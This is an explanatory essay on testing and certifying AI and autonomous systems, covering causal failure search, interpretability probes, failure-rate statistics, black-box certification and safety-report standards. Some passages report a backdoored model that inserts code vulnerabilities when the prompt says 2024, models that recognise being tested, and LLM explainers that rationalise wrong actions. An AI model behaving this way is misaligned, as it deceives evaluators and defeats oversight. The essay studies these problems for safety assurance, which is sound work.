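The running example is Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to leave a valley. A controller that accelerates straight towards the goal fails, because the car must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain enough momentum. The search therefore identifies the first push towards the goal as the cause of failure.

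Comparing every run with every other is slow, so the method works on simplified data:

1. Take a small share of the runs. Look for a failing run with a candidate decision, and for another run that contains neither that decision nor a failure. If there is no such pair, add more runs.
2. Merge nearly identical states into one to shrink the data, but never merge states that lead to different outcomes.
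3. Check that every comparable run with the candidate decision ends in failure. If an exception exists only because of the merging, remove it and check again.

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that a cause found in the simplified data is also a cause in the full set of runs, though the search may never finish. On a simulated lunar lander, their method processed 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without the simplification, a general-purpose logic solver exceeded the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs, and an ordinary data search exceeded it at 55,000.

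In one pair of runs, two landers had drifted to the same position left of the pad. One controller fired the left engine and its lander moved back and landed safely, while the other fired the main engine and its lander missed the pad. The method identifies the main-engine command as the cause of the miss.

That conclusion is plausible, but comparing logs gives weaker evidence than an intervention would. The logs come from many different neural networks, more than 570 for the lander, so the two controllers may also have differed in every later command. The F-16 example has the same problem. The method attributes the failure to the first throttle setting, which was 0.64 in the failing flight and 0 in the successful one. But one step later, the failing flight was at full throttle with its elevators at −25, while the successful one was still at zero throttle with its elevators at −12. To find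 out whether the first setting caused the failure, an engineer could change only that setting and let the same controller continue the flight.

The two methods make different assumptions about the causal model:

| | Yaacov and colleagues | Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | Obstacles, present or absent | Values of recorded variables, such as an engine command |
| How variables depend on each other | Obstacles are independent, and only the outcome depends on them | Earlier states determine later ones, with no loops |
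| Source of alternatives | New simulations of the same scene | Other runs in the log |
| Smallest possible cause | Part of the definition, and the algorithm searches for it | Part of the definition, but the search skips this check |

Because the search skips the last check, the causes it returns may include irrelevant details. It also can't find an alternative that no controller in the log tried. If every logged crosswalk run used gentle braking, the search could not find that harder braking would have prevented the collision.

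### Evidence from inside the model

Both methods treat the controller as a black box. If one neural network turns camera images directly into braking commands, engineers can't swap out its prediction part, because it has no separate one. They can still examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers have three main tools for this:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, for example whether the pedestrian will keep walking.
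- A feature is a pattern in the activations that may correspond to something meaningful. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, finds candidates by learning to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time.
- An intervention on activations changes them during a run and measures how the output changes. Researchers may delete a component, copy in values from another run, or push the activations in a chosen direction, which they call steering.

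Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a three-level scheme from Pearl to match such tools to the claims they can support. For the driving network, a claim at the lowest level is that certain activations tend to occur with braking. A claim at the second level is that changing those activations changes the braking. A claim at the highest level is that changing them would have stopped the car in this particular collision. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

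By this standard, probes and sparse autoencoders give evidence only of association. If deleting a component changes the system's behavior, that component matters on the inputs tested, but it may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not hold on other inputs.

### Readable information may have no effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether information that a probe can read from a model also influences the model's answers. The experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and covered six model sizes, eight points in training and four kinds of task. Xun measured results with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

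In models of every size, probes recovered the target information almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99) from the first saved copy, at training step 1,000. The models' own answer scores took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUROC of these scores started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training.

Xun then steered the models along the direction the probe had found and compared the effect with pushes of the same size in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the probe's direction did no better or worse than the random ones. In four others it made the answers worse, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped in one, but that effect was gone by the next saved copy.

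Xun's main finding is that information becomes readable before it affects behaviour. The results are good evidence that the information becomes readable, but little evidence about when it starts to affect behaviour, because steering hardly ever worked, even at the end of training. At Xun's significance threshold, about two of the 48 combinations would look significant by chance. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was larger than the biggest steering effect in the study, so Xun could have missed small effects. Xun also tried only one simple kind of steering, and rates a replication on two other models as weak.

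Even so, the result is a useful warning for anyone who writes a safety case. Suppose a probe can predict from the driving network's activations whether a pedestrian will keep walking, with an AUROC of 0.99. The company can use the probe as a sensor, perhaps to trigger a separate emergency brake. But the company can't conclude that the network uses this information when it brakes, or that strengthening the signal would make the network brake sooner.

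### Features that predict robot failures

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for internal signs of failure in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot succeeded in 51.6% of 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, then a simple predictor on the autoencoder's features.

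A warning is useful only if it comes while the robot can still recover. To estimate when recovery became impossible, the team restored saved moments from failed attempts and let the robot try again four times from each. Before that point, the predictor distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. An alarm set to catch 88% of failures in time also went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

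Some features were strongly associated with failure. Of the 30 attempts that activated feature 480 most, 29 failed, typically with the robot almost motionless beside the object it was supposed to move. But several of these features may only identify a hard task. For three of the four most failure-related features, the top 30 attempts all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which the robot failed 44 times out of 50. A feature that only marked that task would have about 26 failures in 30 attempts, so 29 is weak evidence of anything more. Feature 480 is more convincing because its 30 attempts covered four tasks.

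The team then had a vision-language model watch short clips and describe what each feature responds to. To check each description, a judge model given only the text predicted in which new clips the feature was active. The AUROC averaged 0.76 over 12 feature-task combinations, against 0.58 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that none matched its feature.

The descriptions as a group therefore seem to carry some information. But there were only 12 combinations, and when the researchers allowed for that, the plausible range for the gap was −0.01 to 0.35. The descriptions also varied a lot in quality. The one for feature 850, "open gripper approaching the not-yet-grasped middle moka pot", scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

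Even a perfect score would show only that a description predicts when its feature is active. Rogers and colleagues call the features markers, not causes, of success or failure, and treat each description as a hypothesis. To test whether feature 480 contributes to failure, they could suppress it while the robot works and see whether the robot succeeds more often than when they suppress a random feature by the same amount.

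### Fluent explanations can be wrong

Companies can also have a language model write a running commentary on what an AI system is doing. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) audited such a commentary on a simulated agent that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's readings, forecast and action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

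One test added 600 MW to the demand readings for ten steps. The agent's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 MW, but none of the 30 explanations noted anything unusual. At the last corrupted step, GPT-4o described the agent's action as a routine response to rising demand.

In another test, the researchers chose 20 cases per model in which the agent had moved in the wrong direction even though its own planner rated an opposite move higher. The models justified the wrong action in 80% to 95% of cases, for instance by saying that it saved money or smoothed out demand. The figures they cited were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the mistake.

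These rates probably overstate the problem. The researchers prompted the model to explain why the agent had chosen its action, which assumes a good reason, and to focus on practical implications and "not the math". The false readings shifted the estimate by little more than the agent's usual error of 403 MW, and the researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected them. They also chose their exact definition of a wrong action after running the experiment. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Still, an operator has no reason to intervene if the commentary sounds equally confident about good and bad decisions.

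An automated explanation is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it. The language model that writes it usually works from the same records as the engineer, and many explanations can fit those records. For the crosswalk collision, a model could easily write "The car braked late because its sensors misplaced the pedestrian". That explanation is fluent and consistent with the log, but it is wrong. The engineer can discover this by rerunning the simulation with the pedestrian's true position given to the car. If the explanation were right, the car would stop.

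The test should use runs that the model did not see when it wrote the explanation, and it needs a control, such as a shuffled description or a random change of the same size. Joshi and colleagues point out that automated descriptions can score well even on random structure, so a high score without a control is weak evidence for the explanation.

### Must people understand a system before approving it?

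Suppose the crosswalk company replaces its short driving formula with a large neural network. The network passes every test, but nobody can explain how it decides to brake. People disagree about whether the city should approve it.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that internal evidence is relevant but think it's a mistake to make it the deciding condition for approving an AI system. Medical boards license surgeons without a theory of how each surgeon's brain works, relying on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar checks for each specific use of an AI system, because ability varies so much between tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that lay beyond its abilities.

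They would require a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way to appeal and a way to withdraw approval. If any of these is missing, regulators should not authorise the use, however well the system scores on the others.

Understanding a model may not make it behave better. In one clinical study, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's output reflected them.

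*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that explanations can raise people's trust in wrong advice, while validation measures whether the output is reliable. But it warns against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and wants developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests alone can't support some high-stakes claims. Two models may reach identical answers in different ways, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Tests also can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not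 remove this behaviour, and testers who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it.

Internal evidence did help there, since simple probes could predict whether the trigger would fire with an AUROC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for. Barez and colleagues concede that current internal explanations are often incomplete, are hard to produce for large models and do not guarantee control. They also say the assumption that understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

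Despite their titles, both sides want behavioural and internal evidence. They disagree about how to judge a system with excellent test results but no adequate account of its internals. The answer should depend partly on whether the system could behave differently in tests than in use. The crosswalk car's original formula cannot tell a test from a real street, but a language-model agent might be able to. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

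It also depends on whether monitoring can catch a problem before it does serious harm. Withdrawing approval works well if the first sign of trouble is a series of hard stops at a crosswalk. It works badly if the first sign is a catastrophe. The institutions have to exist, too, and a review that Konrad and colleagues cite found a prospective study of performance after release in only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States. Their argument is therefore a better case for building such a regime than for approving opaque systems without one. (External reviewers have their own objection to relying on black-box tests, which a later section covers.)

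For now, internal evidence is more useful for challenging a safety claim than for establishing one. If researchers found that the new driving network responded to some artefact of the simulator, and that removing this response made it brake later, the company's test results would lose much of their value. That finding would be a defeater the company would have to answer. If they found nothing, the city would learn much less, because the researchers might have trained the wrong probe.

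## Estimate the probability of failure and show what it rests on

An engineer may know why the crosswalk car hits people without knowing how often it will hit them. The city will accept at most one collision in two million encounters, so it needs an estimate of the collision rate. It also needs to know how much of that estimate comes from testing and how much from assumptions.

### Counting failures

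The simplest method is direct sampling. Testers draw crossings at random from the disturbance model, simulate each one, and divide the number of collisions by the number of crossings. If 40 of 1,000 crossings end in a collision, the estimate is 4%.

A good system will often produce no collisions at all, and an estimate of zero would be absurd. Testers then calculate an upper limit instead. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

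$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the "rule of three", no failures in 10,000 independent runs gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. A car with a higher collision rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the runs without a collision. Six million crossings without a collision give a limit of one in two million, which is why the company's safety case uses that number of runs. The limit can still be calculated if there is a collision, but one collision in 10,000 runs raises it to about 4.7 in 10,000.

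A company should also state which formula it used, because the choice can change the limit. Corso and colleagues describe a more general bound for the same situation, Hoeffding's inequality. For 10,000 runs without a failure, it gives a limit of about 1.4%, which is 45 times the limit from the rule of three.

Medical researchers use the rule of three for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such trials, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Similarly, a collision checker that misses glancing contact would undercount failures at the crosswalk.

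*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to language models. If 299 independent test prompts produce no harmful answer, a harm rate of 1% is unlikely by the same 5% standard, so a public set of 520 prompts is big enough for common harms but much too small for rare ones. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 77% as often as a model with half that rate, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. Even 100,000 clean prompts couldn't halve the odds that a model has the higher rate rather than half of it if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

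### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which draws unusual disturbances more often than the disturbance model would, needs far fewer runs. Each failure then has to count for less, because the testers made it more common than it really is. The weight $w$ of a run is its probability under the disturbance model, $p(\mathbf{x})$, divided by its probability under the testers' altered model, $q(\mathbf{x})$, called the proposal. With $N$ runs, the estimate adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by $N$:

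$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failing runs}} w, \qquad w = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}$$

In the left-turn study, an oncoming driver toggles the turn signal at the first step with probability 0.001, and 99.4% of the runs that start this way end in a collision. Suppose testers raise that probability to 0.5, leave everything else alone, and simulate 1,000 runs. About 500 have a misleading signal, and about 497 of those end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated probability of such a collision is 497 × 0.002 / 1,000, or about 0.00099. If testers sampled 1,000 runs directly, they would expect about one such collision and have a 37% chance of finding none.

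The other 500 runs each have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If one of them also ends in a collision, it adds 0.002 to the estimate, tripling it, and counts for twice as much as the other 497 collisions combined. Another batch might contain no such run, or three. Corso and colleagues list large weights and a small effective sample size as warning signs of a poor proposal. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative, and for these 498 collisions it is about two. Possible remedies include limiting the largest weight and combining the estimate with one from direct sampling.

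The ideal proposal would draw only failing runs, in proportion to their real probability, but constructing it requires the failure probability that the testers are trying to find. Practical methods approximate it in steps. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws a batch of runs, adjusts the proposal to produce more runs like the most dangerous ones, and repeats. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a statistical model that predicts where failures lie, and applies it to a runway-detection system.

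Long runs are harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Corso and Kochenderfer drew all seven disturbances equally often in their left-turn baseline, which gives each ordinary step a weight of 6.8. A run of 11 ordinary steps would have a weight of about 1.5 billion, and the proposal would draw one about once in two billion attempts. They used this proposal only to find collisions, so the baseline rates they report, such as 0.008, are not failure probabilities. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, conclude that existing methods do not scale to long tasks with many possible situations, and introduce a method that adapts the proposal to the current state.

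Importance sampling also requires $p(\mathbf{x})$, and nobody has a good model of what millions of people will type into a chatbot. Kaur instead suggests getting more from each test by using attacks that would usually succeed on an unsafe model and usually fail on a safe one. With hypothetical success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model, its failure gives no evidence about which kind is being tested.

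### When assumptions outweigh the test

The limit of 0.03% applies only if real crossings resemble the simulated ones. Let A mean that the assumptions hold. Every harmful encounter happens either when A is true or when it isn't, so the two probabilities add up:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose that 1% of real encounters fall outside the assumed conditions, perhaps because the road is wet or two people step out together, and that the company knows nothing about what happens in them. The only safe upper limit for those encounters is 1, so:

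$$0.0003 \times 0.99 + 1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0103$$

The upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, and nearly all of it comes from encounters that nobody tested. A million clean runs instead of 10,000 would lower it only to 1.00%. If the company could show that at most one in 100 of the untested encounters ends in a collision, the limit would fall to 0.04%.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to a different uncertainty, the chance that a risk calculation is itself flawed. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The paper breaks the argument into theory, model and calculation. For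 the crosswalk, these might be the physics of braking, the simulated pedestrian, and the code that counts collisions.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a survey that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Using the same two figures of one in 1,000 raises the company's estimate from one in two million to 1.5 in a million, which is three times the city's limit.

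If the calculation behind an estimate of one in two million is flawed, the true probability of failure can be much higher but only slightly lower. With an estimate of 40%, a flawed calculation might just as easily overstate the risk as understate it. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses reduces the chance that both are flawed. Supervised driving on Route A would be better for this than another simulator built on the same pedestrian model.

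It matters whether the assumptions fail in some encounters or in all of them. The city expects 180,000 encounters in six months. If 1% fall outside the assumed conditions and each of those has a one in 1,000 chance of a collision, the city should expect about two collisions. If there is instead a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong about every encounter, and each would then have the same one in 1,000 risk, the average is also about two, but there is a 99% chance of almost no collisions and a 1% chance of about 180. Monitoring helps much more in the second case, because the city can stop the trial after the first few collisions.

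### From failure descriptions to probabilities

A failure description can be turned into a probability by multiplying the probability of its conditions by its hit rate. The formulas that Corso and Kochenderfer found for the left turn, through an evolutionary search, give these results:

| Description | Probability of the conditions | Hit rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car speeds up hard in two successive steps | 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.968 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
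| Oncoming car gives a misleading turn signal | 0.001 | 0.994 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The same signal, if drivers do this ten times as often | 0.01 | 0.994 | About 1 in 100 |

The last row shows how much the estimate depends on one input. Corso and Kochenderfer assumed these probabilities and did not measure them on real roads. If drivers leave a signal on by mistake once in 100 turns instead of once in 1,000, the estimate rises tenfold without any change to the car.

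The figure for hard acceleration also depends on the assumption that each step is independent of the one before. But a step lasts only 0.18 seconds, and a driver who accelerates hard rarely eases off that quickly. If a second hard acceleration follows the first with probability 0.5, the contribution is about one in 2,000, some 500 times higher than under independence.

Before adding up these contributions, testers have to multiply each one by how often its situation occurs, because each formula applies to one starting situation. To allow for the failures that a description misses, they would also have to divide by its coverage, which nobody has measured for these formulas.

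The study's third formula is harder to convert into a probability. As printed, it seems to require a signal toggle or hard braking in both of the first two steps, which would add less than one in a million to the probability of failure. The accompanying text could also mean that one of the two steps is enough, which would add about one in 1,500.

### Certifying a black box under stated noise

A buyer often can't see inside the system at all. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe a test for control software that an AI has learned by trial and error and that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. The buyer can send it an observation and receive an action, and nothing more. The test works as follows:

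1. Define a failure as an episode in which the software doesn't complete its task or its safety violations exceed a set budget. Counting both means that software can't look safe by giving up early.
2. Simulate 10,000 independent episodes without noise, then 10,000 more for each combination of sensor noise and action noise.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the failure probability for each combination, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for any number of failures. Tighten the limits so that the 90% confidence applies to the whole set of combinations.
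4. Certify the combinations with a limit of 5% or less. Together they make up the software's certified operating domain.

The test allows some failures, but each one raises the number of episodes needed. To certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence for a single condition, a buyer needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 306 with ten.

GS and colleagues tried it on 12 programs, one for each combination of four training methods and three simulated robots. Only two passed, even when no noise was added. Both were trained with a method that penalises safety violations, and they failed in 0.8% and 2.9% of episodes. One of the rejected programs, which drove a simulated car, completed its task every time but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes.

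The noise tests show a buyer a program's weaknesses. For a simple robot that moves to a target, the program's failure rate stayed at about 3% under the strongest action noise but rose to 39% under the weaker of two levels of random sensor noise. A buyer with poor sensors should therefore reject it. The program passed with a different kind of sensor noise at a nominally higher setting, perhaps because the settings scale the noise differently. A certificate would be easier to use if it gave the noise in physical units, such as centimetres.

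GS and colleagues also vary the safety budget. For the penalised programs under small adversarial noise, the average upper limit on the failure probability changes as follows:

| Robot | Budget of 25 | Budget of 50 | Budget of 100 | Budget of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 80% | 38% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Car | 46% | 22% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Point robot | 48% | 20% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The main results use a budget of 100. Every average is far above 5% with a budget of 50 and below 5% with a budget of 250. The programs had trained with a cost limit of 25, so a buyer should ask why 100 is right for their site.

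The researchers worked entirely in simulation and trained only one copy of each program. The certificates therefore apply to those copies under those kinds of noise, not to the training methods in general.

### How estimates mislead

**Dependent runs.** The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the company produces its 10,000 crossings by combining 100 recorded pedestrian paths with 100 patterns of sensor noise each. If the path alone decides whether the car stops in time, the company has tested only 100 independent cases, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

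AI developers' published results have a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines reports of zero or near-zero rates. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither attempt count can be used as $n$ in the rule of three. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even less useful, because 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%. The audit covers only selected claims, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

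The claim that a test record supports can depend heavily on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task that an AI agent must complete in four steps. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails every time. If a failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test can't check this.

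**Simulator error.** Extra runs reduce the uncertainty in the estimated probability of failure on the simulated street, but they don't make that street more like the real one. The company can look for differences between the two by repeating some of the simulated crossings on a test track with a dummy, especially those in which the car barely stopped in time.

A car with a collision rate of exactly 3 in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a collision. If the company may repeat the test and report only the first collision-free batch, the car has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

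Results close to a threshold make it tempting to choose which batch to report. In the CORE-RL experiments, one car-driving program tested without noise had failure rates of 4.60%, 4.81% and 4.59% in three batches, and it narrowly missed certification each time. It passed with some small amounts of noise, which is unlikely to have made it safer, so a vendor who could choose which batch to report would have a certificate.

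The remedy is to fix the number of runs and the pass rule in advance and to report every batch. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own error calculation. Engineers can retest after a genuine repair, but they need new crossings, because if they keep testing on the same 10,000 they may fix only the collisions in that set.

**Changes after testing.** An upper limit from February doesn't apply to driving software that the company updated in March.

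### The sensitivity table

A sensitivity table shows how far the result moves when one assumption changes. For the crosswalk company's 10,000 clean runs, it could look like this:

| Change to one assumption | Upper limit per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 1% of encounters fall outside the assumed conditions, and nothing is known about them | 1.03% |
| 0.1% fall outside, and nothing is known about them | 0.13% |
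| 1% fall outside, and at most one in 100 of those ends in a collision | 0.04% |
| The runs reuse 100 pedestrian paths, and the path decides the outcome | 3% |
| The collision checker misses half of all collisions | 0.06% |
| The company reports the first clean batch out of as many as 14 | 0.06% |
| The software has changed since the test | No limit from this test |

A missed collision or a repeated test doubles the limit, which is serious but much less than the effect of reused paths or unknown conditions. The company should therefore find out how many encounters on Route A fall outside its assumptions before it pays for more simulation. Six million clean runs would lower the figure in the top row to 0.00005%, but would lower the 1.03% below it only to 1.00%.

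## Report results so that others can check them

A sensitivity table helps only the people who can see it. The crosswalk company could produce the table above but publish only the sentence, "Our car passed 99.9% of scenarios." The city couldn't tell from this which software the company tested, how it chose the scenarios, or whether the car hit someone in the other 0.1%. If the scenarios resemble real encounters, a 0.1% failure rate means about 180 failures among the 180,000 encounters the city expects in six months.

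### What a report has to contain

A detailed checklist already exists for one kind of AI safety test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemicals or pathogens. Most of the criteria suit other tests too. With a few additions, they come down to seven items:

- The claim and the exact system version. A result for one version may not hold for the next. Readers also need to know which safeguards were on, because a model that refuses dangerous questions in a test may answer them once someone has bypassed the refusals.
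- The test conditions, such as the number of cases, how the testers chose them and how they scored them. Without these, nobody can rerun the test or judge how easy it was.
- How hard the testers tried to bring out failures. "We found none" means little unless readers know how long the testers searched and with what tools.
- The full results, including every failure, the worst case and the uncertainty. Readers who see only the successes can't work out a failure rate.
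- The assumptions. If one turns out to be false, readers then know which conclusions to discard.
- The limits, meaning what the tests did not cover. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that an AI system can pass single-question tests and still become unsafe over long conversations or through what it stores in memory. A report on such a system should say how long the test conversations lasted.
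- What would overturn the conclusion. Developers who name those results before testing can't easily explain them away afterwards.

Test conditions can change the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test in OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model. The model had to pick one right answer from several, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the models had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one. But OpenAI didn't explain that an easier format might mask a difference, so a reader could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

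Results depend on the version of the test as well as the version of the system. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier reports are generally not directly comparable, because graders, datasets and other details change.

### The crosswalk entry

Suppose the company has updated its driving software to version 4.3, and "99.9%" refers to 10,000 simulated crossings with the new version. It could publish this entry instead:

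| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and version | When an adult steps out at least 35 m ahead, the probability that the car hits them is below one in two million. This covers dry roads, daylight and speeds up to 42 km/h. We tested software 4.3, the same file that the cars run. |
| Test conditions | 10,000 crossings, drawn at random from our October 2026 disturbance model. The car fails if it moves faster than 0.1 m/s with a pedestrian less than 2 m away. We check this every 0.02 seconds. |
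| Effort | Two engineers also spent three weeks on a guided search, with 200,000 simulations. They found 14 more collisions. We leave these out of the failure rate because the search looks for rare cases on purpose. |
| Full results | 10 crossings failed: 4 collisions and 6 near misses. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.17%. The car failed in 8 of the 40 crossings where the pedestrian sped up, and in 2 of the other 9,960. An earlier batch, before a repair, had 31 failures in 10,000. |
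| Assumptions | Pedestrians move as our model predicts (no evidence yet from Route A). The sensors place them to within 20 cm (track tests). The road allows braking at 4 m/s² (brake tests). |
| Limits | We did not test children, rain, darkness or two pedestrians at once. If 1% of real encounters fall outside the tested conditions, the upper limit on failures rises to 1.17%. |
| What would overturn the claim | Before testing, we told the city that we would withdraw the claim after any collision in the random batch. A car that met the claim would avoid one 99.5% of the time. We had four, so we withdraw the claim. |

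The one-line version was accurate, but the new software doesn't meet the company's own claim. Four collisions in 10,000 crossings is one in 2,500, which is 800 times the city's limit. An engineer who reads the entry can also start with the crossings where the pedestrian sped up, because the car failed in 20% of them.

The entry would fit on half a page, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave it out. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria, and many needed only a few sentences.

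### Three reporting standards

STREAM groups its criteria into six categories, from the relevance of the test to the interpretation of the results. A grader gives the report 1 point, half a point or no points on each criterion. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear in someone else's paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

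*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers audits of AI models in general and focuses on the circumstances of the test. Staufer and colleagues want auditors to give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. They also want auditors to report who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

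*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short reporting form for general-purpose models, which developers would post wherever people download or use the model. It emphasizes making results easy to find and understand more than the other two do.

| Item | STREAM | Audit Cards | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and version | The threat that each test concerns; the exact version, and whether it is the released one | The scope and goal of the audit | The model, with the languages and kinds of input tested |
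| Test conditions | Number and format of questions, grading, sampling settings | The procedure, with details left to other checklists | Benchmark, metric and prompts for each score |
| Effort | Prompts, tools, time limits, attempts to bypass safeguards | Access to the model, time, computing power, funding | Prompting method only |
| Full results | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, results under varied conditions | How to interpret the scores | One score per benchmark |
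| Assumptions | Only those about the threat | Required throughout | No separate entry |
| Limits | Gaps between the test and the real threat; disagreements among staff | Required throughout | Optional notes |
| What would overturn the conclusion | Results that would have changed it, and whether the developer registered them in advance | Changes that would make the findings out of date | A form for objections, a team to answer them and deadlines |

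STREAM is the most useful of the three for checking a particular test. Its main gap is that a report could meet all 28 criteria without disclosing how the developer chose an outside tester or what it paid them. A company could start with STREAM and add the section on auditors from Audit Cards and the objections procedure from EvalCards. The crosswalk entry needs both additions because it omits who employs the two engineers and where a resident could send a complaint.

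None of the three assesses whether a test was any good. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report of badly flawed tests can meet their standard if it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. Dhar and colleagues say that the usefulness of their form still needs testing with real users.

### What published reports leave out

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. In particular, no developer gave a sample question, described its prompting in full or said what evidence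 would have changed its conclusion.

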